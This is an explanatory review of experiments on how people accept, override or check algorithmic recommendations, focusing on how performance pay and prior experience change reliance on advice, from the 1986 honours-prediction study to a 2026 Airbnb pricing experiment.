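# How performance pay and prior experience affect people's use of algorithmic recommendations

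## What it means to accept, override or check a recommendation

In many kinds of work, an algorithm now proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, software flags a spot on a scan and a radiologist reads it, or a program scores a defendant's risk and a judge rules. The algorithm's proposal, which may be an answer, an estimate or a label, is called a recommendation. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists run experiments on what people do with recommendations. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple form of this arrangement. A reviewer sees a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions, and above the table is one figure for one year, "according to the AI. Is this correct?"

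If the reviewer clicks "Correct", she accepts the recommendation. If she clicks "Incorrect", she overrides it, because her final answer differs from the algorithm's. Before clicking, she can check the recommendation by finding the right column, making sure that the row shows the right type of emission, and looking at the unit, but she does not have to.

Experimenters have trouble observing whether people check a recommendation, because a reviewer who clicks "Correct" after reading for a minute records the same answer as one who clicks it after two seconds. So they time each screen, or they plant errors and count how many go uncorrected. Time is a rough guide at best, since a slow reviewer may be careful or just confused. For chatbot users, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest also tracking whether users click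 through to the sources.

### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, most experiments use a procedure from older research on human advisers, the judge-advisor system. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* credits it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The usual measure, which goes back to Harvey and Fischer (1997), is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

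weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a room costs 60 a night, the algorithm recommends 100, and the participant settles on 80. The participant has moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight on the recommendation is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who stays at 60 and 1 for someone who moves to 100.

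If a person weights their own estimate and the algorithm's in proportion to how precise each seems, a weight of w on the algorithm's estimate implies that they treat it as w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). Precision here is the inverse of the variance of the errors. A weight of 0.5 implies equal precision, and 0.8 implies that the algorithm's estimate is four times as precise. If it really is four times as precise and its errors are unrelated to the person's, a weight of 0.5 is too low.

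The measure is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close together. With a first estimate of 60, advice of 62 and a final answer of 66, the weight is 3, mostly because the denominator is small. The weight is negative when a person moves away from the advice. Earlier studies found that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their first estimate, though *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* argues that those studies could not properly test for a steady decline. Himmelstein (2022) describes an experiment on distances between European capitals in which people discounted both advice very near their own estimate and advice very far from it.

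Averages of the measure can also hide differences in how people use advice. Himmelstein found that weights bunch at 0 and 1, with a third group of people who compromise somewhere in between. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone goes halfway, or that half the people ignore the advice and half copy it. If a bonus raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5, everyone may have moved a little, or one person in ten may have switched from ignoring the algorithm to copying it.

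### Right and wrong advice

Weight of advice does not suit the emissions task, where a recommendation is either right or wrong. There, researchers sort decisions into a two-by-two table. Take ten invented cases, in which the algorithm is right on eight and wrong on two:

| | Advice right (8 cases) | Advice wrong (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 | 1 (over-reliance) |
| Overridden | 2 (under-reliance) | 1 |

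The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepted, here 1 of 2, or 50%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person overrode, here 2 of 8, or 25%. Beck and colleagues use the same formulas but call the first rate undercorrection and the second overcorrection. Because this example has only two wrong recommendations, changing the decision on one of them moves the over-reliance rate by 50 points. Experiments with few wrong recommendations have the same weakness.

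This reviewer accepted seven recommendations, a rate of 70%, and made seven good calls. A colleague with the same acceptance rate who accepted only right recommendations would have made nine. Another with the same rate who accepted both wrong recommendations and five right ones would have made five.

Counting acceptances also overstates how often the advice changed someone's answer. Suppose the first reviewer had written down her own answers beforehand and got six right: four of the eight on which the algorithm was right, and both of those on which it was wrong. She would already have agreed with the algorithm in four of her seven acceptances. The advice would have changed her answer in the other three, twice for the better and once for the worse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out measures for this. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched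 to the algorithm's answer, here 3 of 6. Two further ratios separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched (2 of 4). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person didn't switch (1 of 2).

All of this requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked for this first answer. The design makes everyone think about the case before the recommendation appears, which a busy office may not require. It also does not fit every kind of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's long answer may be partly right, and that a user may reshape it over many turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance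 to count.

### Why a high acceptance rate is neither good nor bad

In the invented example, the reviewer alone would have got six cases right and the algorithm alone eight, but together they got seven. An analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), also found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The reviewer would have got more cases right by accepting more recommendations, but if the algorithm had been right on only three cases in ten, she would have done better by accepting fewer. This is why *Explain To Decide* (2023) uses the relative accuracy of person and machine to judge whether reliance is appropriate.

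Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and showed them the judgment of a language model, GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode the model on 30.5% of all trials, rejecting correct advice on 20.8% and incorrect advice on 9.7%. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. The experiment's four groups scored between 62% and 67%, but would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

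If people had overridden right and wrong advice at the same rates, but the model had been right on only 40% of listings, they would have scored about 52%, compared with 40% if they had accepted every recommendation.

A person who is less accurate than a model on average may still be right to override it in a particular case. For example, a car buyer may know that a car was in a flood when the model does not. Such cases are hard to recognise, and checking for them takes time. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that acceptance alone is not enough to infer that people are relying on recommendations well.

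### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people turn away from an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and Irlenbusch treats aversion and appreciation as patterns that depend on the setting. An override does not by itself show aversion, because the person may be right. Nor does a low weight of advice, since people also discount advice from other people, and some may refuse an algorithm on principle.

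Automation bias means accepting automated advice without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called excessive reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse". Automation bias concerns how a person reached an answer, whereas over-reliance concerns only whether the accepted answer was wrong. A reviewer who reads the emissions table closely and still misses a subtle mistake has over-relied despite making an effort. A reviewer who accepts a correct recommendation without looking at the table shows automation bias but makes no error. Performance pay might plausibly make the careless reviewer look at the table, but it is much less clear how it could help the careful one, who lacked knowledge.

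### Ways of paying participants

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, examined how 97 studies of people working with AI paid their participants, who were all workers on crowdsourcing sites, where people do short tasks for money. Some studies paid a fixed sum, such as $2.50, regardless of accuracy. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus. The simplest bonus is a set amount per correct answer, such as 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. One study paid $5 to anyone with an accuracy above 65%, which gives people little reason to try harder if they are sure to pass or sure to fail. Another paid 50 cents for a numerical forecast within five percentiles of the truth, and 10 cents less for each further five percentiles. A third drew one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was right, so with ten predictions, each correct one would be worth 10 cents on average. All of these bonuses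 are performance pay because they rise with the person's own accuracy.

Tournament pay rewards people for being more accurate than other participants. Beck and colleagues offered half their reviewers, chosen at random, a bonus if they finished in the top 10%. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) compared fixed pay, individual performance pay and tournament pay in a price estimation task. When everyone in a tournament sees the same advice, a person who accepts all of it ties with everyone else who does so, and may have to override some of it to win.

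One scheme in Kaur and colleagues' review paid 5 cents for a right final answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, a gap of 7 cents. The larger this gap, the more a reviewer can earn by checking the advice. If the advice is right on 80% of cases and a reviewer who checks ends up right on 95%, checking earns about 1 cent more per case under this scheme, or 0.75 cents without the penalty. Few people would read a dense table for that amount. If checking doesn't make the reviewer more accurate, it earns nothing extra, however large the bonus for accuracy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that the usual scheme rewards only the final answer, whether the person relied on the AI or worked the answer out independently.

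Participants' beliefs about their pay also matter. In one study, researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants, then paid it to everyone. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how pay might have affected their results.

### Kinds of experience, and why they are harder to study

Domain experience usually means years in a job. Years are easy to ask about but are a poor measure of practice, since a claims handler in a busy office may settle more cases in two years than another does in ten. Counting the cases handled avoids this problem, but a person who never learns how the cases turned out can repeat one mistake for a whole career. Measured skill is accuracy on test cases without advice, and it bears most directly on whether an override is wise. Familiarity with the task is narrower than any of these. An estate agent with thirty years' experience may never have priced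 holiday lets on a screen, while a student halfway through an experiment has done it many times. Confidence is a belief about one's own skill, and it can be badly wrong. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

Published work often treats these as the same. Raees and Papangelis found that studies mostly measure expertise by self-report, and that 20 of the 22 they reviewed used novices. Mishra and colleagues asked participants about their knowledge of cars, but they admitted only people who had bought or evaluated a used car and excluded professional dealers, so "high expertise" in their sample means a keen buyer.

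Researchers can assign pay at random. With enough participants, the group on a bonus and the group on fixed pay then differ, on average, only in how they are paid, so a gap in how often they override recommendations comes from the pay. That result applies to the sum and the people tested, and a few pence on a crowdsourcing site may be a poor model of a salary. Researchers can rarely assign experience at random. People with twenty years in a trade are older than newcomers, they chose to stay, their employers kept them, and they may get harder cases. If they override more, any of these could be the reason. Most findings on experience therefore compare people who also differ in other ways, and statistical controls remove only the differences that somebody measured.

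Weight of advice can make experienced people look more averse to an algorithm even when their final estimates are more accurate. Suppose the true price is 100 and the algorithm recommends 100. A newcomer starts at 60 and moves to 80, halfway to the recommendation, for a weight of 0.5. A veteran starts at 90 and moves to 92, for a weight of 0.2. The veteran looks more averse to the algorithm but finishes 8 away from the true price, while the newcomer finishes 20 away. Analysts therefore need to know how accurate the first estimates were before they call the veteran stubborn. Researchers can get closer to a causal answer about experience by training a random half of their participants first, but this measures the effect of an hour's practice, which may be quite different from the effect of ten years in a job.

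## The view that performance pay draws people away from a good rule

Some early experiments with decision rules found that people did worse when accuracy earned them money, although economists generally expect such pay to make people work harder and do better. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, told them how accurate it was, and warned them that it would be hard to beat. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reports that participants who earned nothing for accuracy got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction used the formula less and got 63% right.

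Camerer and Hogarth's explanation starts from the usual assumption that pay increases effort. But someone who already has a formula can't do much with extra effort except think about the individual student, and so begins to adjust the formula's answer or ignore it. If the formula predicts better than the person does, the adjustments make the answers worse on average. Camerer and Hogarth connect this to a 1989 review of nearly a hundred field studies, which found that experts in law, medicine, psychiatry and graduate admissions often predicted worse than simple formulas.

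To break even when overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions, a person has to choose cases in which the formula is wrong at least half the time. The honours formula is wrong three times in ten. Suppose a participant follows it on 15 students and overrides it on five. If the formula was wrong about two of those five, the participant gains two correct predictions and loses three, finishing with 13 right instead of 14. With a rule that is right 95% of the time, the break-even point is still one half, but there are far fewer errors to find.

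People can also put effort into looking for a better method. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, distinguish this from working longer or concentrating harder, and expect it to lower performance at first and raise it later. A participant who tries to improve on the formula therefore does worse at first, has little time to make up the loss in 20 predictions, and cannot make it up at all if no better method exists.

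### Pay with and without a formula

If this account is right, the same reward should help people who have no formula and hurt people who have one. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, tested both. Participants sorted companies' bonds into four rating categories using three measures of financial performance, and some of them also had a score that served as a decision aid. The reward was a prize for the two most accurate of 51 participants, worth about $121 each in 1997 money. Camerer and Hogarth give the average number of correct ratings:

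| | No prize | Prize for the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

The prize increased correct ratings by 0.94 for people without the aid and reduced them by 0.34 for people with it. Without the aid, feedback also raised correct ratings to 5.55, and having to justify answers in writing raised them to 5.31. Feedback and justification plausibly make people think harder about each company, which helps when they have no better guide. Ashton's subtitle describes the effects of incentives, feedback and justification as "paradoxical", though for people with the aid, Camerer and Hogarth report only the effect of the prize.

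People competing for the prize still did better with the aid than without it (6.04 correct ratings versus 5.58). But the aid's benefit fell from 1.74 correct ratings to 0.46, and nearly three-quarters of that drop came from better work by people who had no aid.

The prize also makes the result harder to interpret because it is tournament pay, and people rarely win a tournament by following the same advice as everyone else. Some participants may have overridden the aid as a gamble, knowing that this lowered their expected score. Among people with the aid, the variance of scores rose from 1.85 to 3.35 when there was a prize. Among people without the aid, it fell from 3.57 to 1.74, which is closer to the usual effect of pay. The higher variance is consistent with gambling, but participants may equally have believed they could do better than the aid. Paying for each correct rating would have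 removed the reason to gamble.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a partly similar result with AI assistance. A bonus for accuracy reduced how much raters benefited from the assistance and didn't raise their overall accuracy. Raters seemed to do better on harder examples when they had a bonus. But the bonus did not reduce over-reliance, as it should have if it had made raters set aside the AI's answers in general.

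### Penalties and the urge to try something else

Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied how pay can make effort lead to worse answers, using a task in which participants had no formula to abandon. In the first of their five experiments, 121 people learned a hidden relationship by trial and error. On each turn, participants saw one number, chose another between 1 and 1,000, and received a score. The score started at 500 and fell with the square of the error. An error of 50 left 475 points under lenient scoring and −750 under harsh scoring, and a third version fell in between. The experimenters did not explain the scoring. About half the participants earned one cent for each point their average score was above zero, up to $5.

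Under lenient scoring, paid participants missed the right number by 141 on average and unpaid participants by 211. Under harsh scoring, the paid group did slightly worse, missing by 199 while the unpaid group missed by 181, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the middle version, pay made almost no difference. The effect of pay differed across the scoring versions by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence that harsh penalties cancel the benefit of pay is stronger than the evidence that they reverse it. Camerer and Hogarth nevertheless list the harsh version among the cases in which pay hurts.

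Hogarth and colleagues think that people keep a method when their scores are good and drop it when their scores are bad, and that pay strengthens both tendencies. Participants' answers partly support this. In the second round of 30 turns, pay made answers much steadier under lenient scoring and slightly more erratic under harsh scoring.

The same habit could lead someone to abandon the honours formula. The formula is wrong about roughly six students in 20, and a person who has just missed out on 10 cents may take each error as a reason to try something else. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) summarises a similar suggestion by Arkes and colleagues, that people who learn the outcome of each prediction are more likely to change their approach after an error. Even the best approach produces errors, so these people may abandon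 it.

Later experiments in the same series limit how far this explanation applies. In the third experiment, Hogarth and colleagues changed the payment so that even poor scores earned something. Paid participants then spent longer on the first round than unpaid participants (28.7 minutes against 21.1) but were no more or less accurate. In the fifth, participants saw the correct number after every turn. Harsh scoring now produced better answers than lenient scoring, and pay again had no effect on accuracy.

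### When pay helps, hurts or does nothing

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. They compare performance to production, with mental effort as the labour and a person's knowledge, habits and tricks as the capital. How much each contributes depends on the task. People rarely have time to acquire new knowledge in a short experiment, so pay mainly changes how much effort they make, and its effect on performance depends on what more effort can achieve.

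Performance pay helps most when people can already do the task but would otherwise put in little effort. Libby and Lipe (1992) had participants study 28 safeguards that an auditor might look for in a firm, such as mutilating spoiled cheques. Participants paid per item spent about three minutes longer on the task and recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those on fixed pay. When participants only had to recognise the items on a new list, paying per item hardly helped (16.3 against 15.8). Extra effort helps people retrieve items from memory but adds little when the items are in front of them.

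Pay doesn't change average performance when a task is so easy that people are already near the top, or so hard that effort doesn't help. In a 1968 experiment, people heard four digits and repeated them, adding 0 or 1 to each. Larger rewards made their pupils dilate more, a sign of effort, but they already got 88% right for the smaller reward and did no better. People bidding for a company against a better-informed seller also did no better when real money was at stake, because the best bid is very difficult to work out.

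Performance pay can make people do worse when the obvious approach is wrong. Glucksberg (1962) offered prizes for speed on a puzzle that takes a sudden insight to solve. When the puzzle came with a helpful visual clue, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. Without the clue, the prizes raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes, and fewer people found the answer. Camerer and Hogarth also count the honours formula as a case where pay can hurt, since following it takes little thought and thinking more makes the answer worse.

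People's knowledge can therefore matter as much as their pay. In a 1990 experiment by Awasthi and Pratt, for example, pay sharply reduced errors only among people who scored high on a test of perceptual skill.

The most common result in Camerer and Hogarth's review is that pay has no effect on average performance. Of the entries in their table that have a clear standard of performance, 27 show no effect, 22 an improvement and nine a loss. Most of the 27 come from bargaining, markets and choices between gambles. Pay matters more often in judgement tasks, and three of the nine losses are the experiments of Arkes, Ashton and Hogarth, which all involve predicting something from a few numbers. The counts are only a rough guide, because Camerer and Hogarth included the studies they happened to know of, along with a search of four economics journals, and they call their paper an informed essay.

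The framework can explain almost any result afterwards, because researchers can call the effort productive if pay helped and counterproductive if it hurt. When people decide with an algorithm's recommendation, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring beforehand how accurate the person and the algorithm each are alone, and how well the person spots the algorithm's errors. The framework then predicts that pay will hurt performance when the algorithm is more accurate than the person and the person can't tell when it is wrong.

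### How strong the evidence is

The 1986 difference is only three percentage points, and Camerer and Hogarth report it inconsistently. Their text gives 66% for the unpaid group and 63% for the group paid 10 cents per correct answer. Their table gives 70%, 64% and 66%, apparently for no pay, pay per correct answer and a prize for the best of 16. The unpaid group is ahead of the 10-cent group in both versions, but the gap is six points in the table.

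Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth say only that one can interpret giving up the formula as effort. People might also have given it up without thinking any harder, because losing 10 cents annoyed them or because they took the bonus as a hint that the experimenter wanted their own opinion. Timing each prediction would have helped separate these explanations.

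The sums were also small. Twenty correct predictions would have earned $2, always following the formula would have earned about $1.40, and the paid group, which was right 63% of the time, earned about $1.26. Losing 14 cents gives people little reason to ignore a hunch, and a doctor or a judge has far more to lose by departing from a good rule. Camerer and Hogarth doubt that larger sums would change much, because in their review going from no pay to some pay mattered more often than going from a little pay to a lot. But they had few direct tests of this with people who had a good formula.

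In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth described many of the studies in which pay hurts performance as likely to be controversial, and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them. Of the experiments in their review, Ashton's comes closest to replicating the 1986 result, but it used a different task and tournament pay. Hogarth and colleagues gave participants no formula. There is much more evidence that formulas outperform experts in many fields than that pay makes people abandon formulas.

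Newer evidence does show that pay can make people consult an algorithm less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let them consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of six questions, against 5.44 without money at stake. Pay also reduced requests for advice in the next experiment, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question. But the researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong, so consulting it less helped, and accuracy in the first experiment rose from 10% to 17%. These results don't show whether people would also turn away from advice that was usually right.

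Older evidence also shows that money can push people towards a simple rule. In some experiments, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, the best rule is to guess red every time, but people usually mix their guesses. In a 1964 experiment of this kind, participants chose the more likely light 70% of the time without pay, 77% with a small reward and 93% with a larger one. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that the unpaid participants varied their guesses to relieve boredom, and that money made people willing to put up with it.

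People's beliefs about their own skill could explain why this result differs from that of the honours experiment. Someone guessing which light will come on can see that red comes up more often and has no special insight to add, whereas someone reading a student's grades may feel able to beat a formula. Sieck and Arkes tested whether such overconfidence leads people to neglect a good rule. Students predicted whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look at the predictions of an equation that was right for about 77% of the jurors. They seldom looked, did worse than the equation and were far too sure of themselves. Telling them the correct answers did not correct their overconfidence. More intensive feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy did reduce it, and they then relied more on the equation and made better predictions.

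Sieck and Arkes did not vary pay, so the link to money is an inference. If it holds, a bonus gives people a stronger reason to rely on whichever they think is better, their own judgment or the formula. It would draw them away from a good formula when they overrate themselves, as the more knowledgeable participants did in another of Arkes and colleagues' experiments, and towards it when they don't. In at least one experiment from 2026, paid participants made more use of good advice, which is consistent with the second case.

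## The view that performance pay makes people use good advice more

Greiner and colleagues published the 2026 experiment in *Management Science* that January. In an early summary, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues reported that paid participants worked longer but also moved further towards the algorithm's advice. They contrasted this with the experiments of Arkes and Ashton, which had the opposite result.

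The 1,489 participants each estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb listings in Vienna. Each listing came with a photo, a description, the average review scores and a map. About a third of the participants worked alone. Another third gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and then gave a final one. The rest did the same, but read that the advice also drew on human experts. Within each third, people received fixed pay, performance pay or tournament pay, which made nine groups of 142 to 186 people. The participants' average age was about 25, and roughly half had a university degree.

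The algorithm was a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Greiner and colleagues built it from data on Vienna listings collected in June 2021. They removed hotel rooms, shared rooms, and listings with inexperienced hosts or prices below $30 or above $300, which left 5,426 listings. The model took eight inputs, such as the number of beds, the district and the average review score. Participants saw each listing's photo and written description, which the algorithm could not use.

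### How far pay moved people

Greiner and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice, setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The first two rows of the table show how much each kind of pay raised the weight over fixed pay among people with plain AI advice. The last two rows show how much the human-expert description raised it over plain AI advice under the same pay.

| | Listing 1 | Listings 2–5 | Listings 6–10 |
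|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay | +0.143 | +0.093 | +0.090 |
| Tournament pay | +0.045 (not significant) | +0.057 | +0.070 |
| Human-expert description, fixed pay | +0.089 | +0.039 (not significant) | +0.052 |
| Human-expert description, performance pay | −0.022 | −0.006 | +0.010 |

For someone who guesses 60 and sees advice of 100, an extra weight of 0.09 means a final answer 3.60 closer to the advice. This is a modest change. The effect of performance pay was largest on the first listing, then stayed at about 0.09 to the end. The early drop may be noise, because the estimate for the first listing uses only one answer per person and could easily be off by 0.07 in either direction. Performance pay increased the weight on advice both among participants who overrated their own accuracy and among those who didn't.

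Tournament pay had a smaller, slower effect than performance pay. That fits the incentive to differ from rivals who see the same advice, though the tournament still moved people towards the algorithm on average. When Greiner and colleagues repeated the analysis without capping the weights, the two kinds of pay had almost the same effect (0.109 for the tournament and 0.112 for performance pay). Part of the tournament's effect therefore comes from weights below 0 or above 1. Some contestants may have gone past the advice to give a different answer from their rivals, but this is only a guess, because weights also become extreme when the first estimate is close to the advice.

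### Where the extra effort went

Performance pay also made people take longer. Among those with plain AI advice, it added 24 seconds on the first listing and about 8 seconds on each of the next four. On the last five it added less than 4 seconds, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

People spent nearly all of this time on the first estimate, before they saw the advice. Averaged over the ten listings, performance pay added 6.4 seconds to the first estimate and 0.9 seconds to the final one, though the 0.9-second increase is not statistically different from zero. Tournament pay added 5.6 seconds before the advice and 0.4 seconds after it.

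The extra seconds did little to improve first estimates. Among people with plain AI advice, first estimates were no more accurate under either kind of pay. Among people who had read the human-expert description, performance pay reduced the error in first estimates by about 2.8 a night. So participants on performance pay mostly did what Camerer and Hogarth would expect of people who lack the knowledge to do better, which is to try harder without improving. Unlike the participants in the 1986 experiment, they then relied more on the advice.

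People on fixed pay used the algorithm to save effort. Those who knew they would get advice spent about 6 seconds less on their first estimate than those who worked alone, and performance pay roughly offset that reduction.

Participants' own accounts suggest that performance pay and tournament pay did not increase use of the algorithm by making it seem more credible. In a final questionnaire, people on either scheme reported using the algorithm about eight points more than people on fixed pay, who put their use at about 47. But performance pay did not significantly change how credible they found it, and tournament pay raised that rating by only 0.4 on a scale of about ten, a borderline significant difference. Neither group reported using other information less. People on fixed pay may have already thought the advice was decent but not bothered to act on it, or they may have preferred to keep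 their own number when being wrong did not reduce their pay.

### Describing the advice as partly human

The last third of participants read that "human-centered AI" combined the random forest with the expertise of five people who knew the Viennese property market and had priced Airbnb apartments. Under fixed pay, this description raised the weight of advice by 0.089 on the first listing, about 60% of the effect of performance pay on that listing. The effect then fell to between 0.04 and 0.05.

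Under performance pay, describing the advice as partly human made almost no difference to the weight people gave it. On the first listing, the description's effect was 0.111 smaller than under fixed pay, which eliminated it. On later listings, the effect was about 0.04 smaller, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance, but the remaining effect was also close to zero. Performance pay and the description may both reduce the same reluctance to use the advice. Someone who already moves towards the advice to earn more has less reluctance left for the description to remove. Equivalently, on later listings, performance pay added about 0.09 to the weight of plain AI advice but only about 0.05 to the weight of advice described as partly human.

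Irlenbusch takes the result under fixed pay to suggest that people are more receptive to AI when it seems to complement human judgment rather than replace it. Greiner and colleagues ran a follow-up survey to test whether it matters how the experts' judgment is combined with the model's. Each of the 1,516 respondents read one of six descriptions of the advice. In five of them, the advice was a plain average of the model and the experts, the model counted for 80%, the experts adjusted the model's estimate, the model adjusted theirs, or the two worked together. The sixth was the original wording, which gave no details. Average credibility was between 6.06 and 6.21 out of 10 for every version. This is weak evidence that the details don't matter, since more than a third of the respondents could not correctly recall which description they had read, and nobody had to act on the advice. No group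 read about a purely algorithmic estimate, so the survey also can't show why mentioning experts had an effect.

### Why relying more was the right response

Greiner and colleagues checked whether the advice deserved the extra weight by using each person's first estimate and the algorithm's advice together to predict the true price:

true price ≈ constant + 0.85 × advice + 0.05 × first estimate

These figures are for people with plain AI advice. For people who worked alone, whose estimates the algorithm could not have influenced, the figures are 0.87 and 0.03. If the algorithm's estimate is 10 higher, the true price tends to be about 8.50 higher. If a participant's estimate is 10 higher and the advice is the same, the true price tends to be 30 to 50 cents higher. The best combination of the two estimates would put about 94% to 97% of the weight on the algorithm's, and participants on fixed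 pay put much less weight on it than that.

The result is striking because participants could see the photo and read the description. What they learned from these added little to the algorithm's price prediction, which already used details such as the number of beds and the district. Participants' first estimates were about as uninformative under performance pay and tournament pay as under fixed pay.

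Because the advice was good on these listings, moving towards it was nearly always right, so blind deference would have looked the same as careful judgement of the algorithm. Paid participants spent hardly any extra time after the advice appeared, which gives some reason to suspect deference, though a person may need only a second to see that a price looks plausible. The experiment can't show that pay would have led people to reject a bad estimate. If they were mainly deferring, the same bonus would have moved them towards bad advice too.

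### Why accuracy barely improved

The advice made estimates much more accurate, cutting the average error in the nightly price by about 18 on the first listing and by 23 to 24 on the later ones. Pay added little to this. In their early summary, Greiner and colleagues reported that incentives improved performance both with and without advice, but their 2024 abstract mentions only effort and reliance. The later analysis finds that pay mostly had no statistically significant effect on final errors.

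Most of the explanation is arithmetic. Among people with advice, Greiner and colleagues found that a full unit of weight, the difference between ignoring the algorithm and copying it, went with an error about 3.3 lower. Performance pay raised the weight by about 0.09, so the expected gain is

0.09 × 3.3 ≈ 0.3

or 30 cents on a night's stay. Even on the first listing, where pay had its largest effect, the same sum gives less than 50 cents. The experiment could measure the effect of pay on errors only to within about 1 in either direction. Detecting a gain of 0.3 reliably would take something like twenty times as many participants.

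The figure of 3.3 looks oddly small beside the gain of more than 20 from having advice at all, and it probably understates how much a given person gains by moving towards the advice. It comes from comparing answers in which people gave the advice a high weight with answers in which they gave it a low one. Someone whose first estimate was already close to the advice has little reason to move, so low weights often go with small errors. This makes ignoring the algorithm look less harmful than it is for a person who starts far from the advice.

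Greiner and colleagues argue that large differences between participants, both in their first estimates and in how much weight they gave the advice, hid the benefit of performance pay. They tested this by recalculating the final estimates with some of the variation removed. When they kept everyone's first estimate but gave each person the average weight for their group, performance pay reduced the error by about 1.5, which is statistically significant. When they used weights predicted by their statistical model instead, the reduction was 1.3. When they kept each person's own weights but gave everyone the same first estimate, it was 0.3. Tournament pay made no significant difference in any of these versions for people with plain AI advice, and Greiner and colleagues note that the pattern is not consistent.

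The same average weight on advice can produce different gains in accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true price and the advice are both 100. One participant first guesses 95 and another 40, and on fixed pay both give the advice a weight of 0.5. A bonus then raises the first participant's weight to 0.68 and leaves the second's unchanged. The average weight rises by 0.09, but the average error falls by only 0.45, because the participant who changed was already nearly right. If both had raised their weights by 0.09, the average error would have fallen by about 2.9. The recalculations are therefore evidence that a bonus could have improved accuracy if it had raised everyone's weight equally, but not that it did, since real participants differ.

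The results for people without advice partly match Ashton's. On listings 2 to 5, tournament pay cut their error by about 10, a significant improvement, but it did not improve the accuracy of people with plain AI advice. The improvement was smaller and not significant on the other six listings, so the result on listings 2 to 5 may be due to chance. The loss that Ashton found among people with an aid did not reappear.

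### Why the result differs from the one in 1986

| | Honours predictions (1986) | Airbnb prices (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes or no | A price |
| Advice | A formula, right 70% of the time | A random forest's estimate |
| Own answer before the advice | Not required | Required |
| Effect of performance pay on use of the advice | Fell | Rose |
| Effect of performance pay on accuracy | Fell from 66% to 63% | No clear change |

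The simplest explanation is chance, because the 1986 gap is small and uncertain. The increase in weight under performance pay in the Airbnb task is nearly four times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate might be off by luck. If only one of the two results is a fluke, it is much more likely to be the older one. A large rerun of the honours task would settle this, which Greiner and colleagues have not tested because they used a different task. Chance is less convincing as an explanation for both the 1986 gap and Ashton's drop, though Ashton's drop was also small.

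The tasks also differ in ways that could matter. Someone predicting a price can benefit from the advice by moving only part of the way towards it, whereas someone predicting honours has to either accept the formula's answer or override it. The algorithm also offered a much larger improvement in the Airbnb task. The random forest removed a large part of people's error, while people who strayed from the honours formula lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. Anyone who had guessed 60 and saw a recommendation of 100 also had an obvious reason to doubt their guess. People may also find a student's grades easier to interpret than rents in Vienna. Neither experiment varied the type of answer or the size of the algorithm's advantage, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

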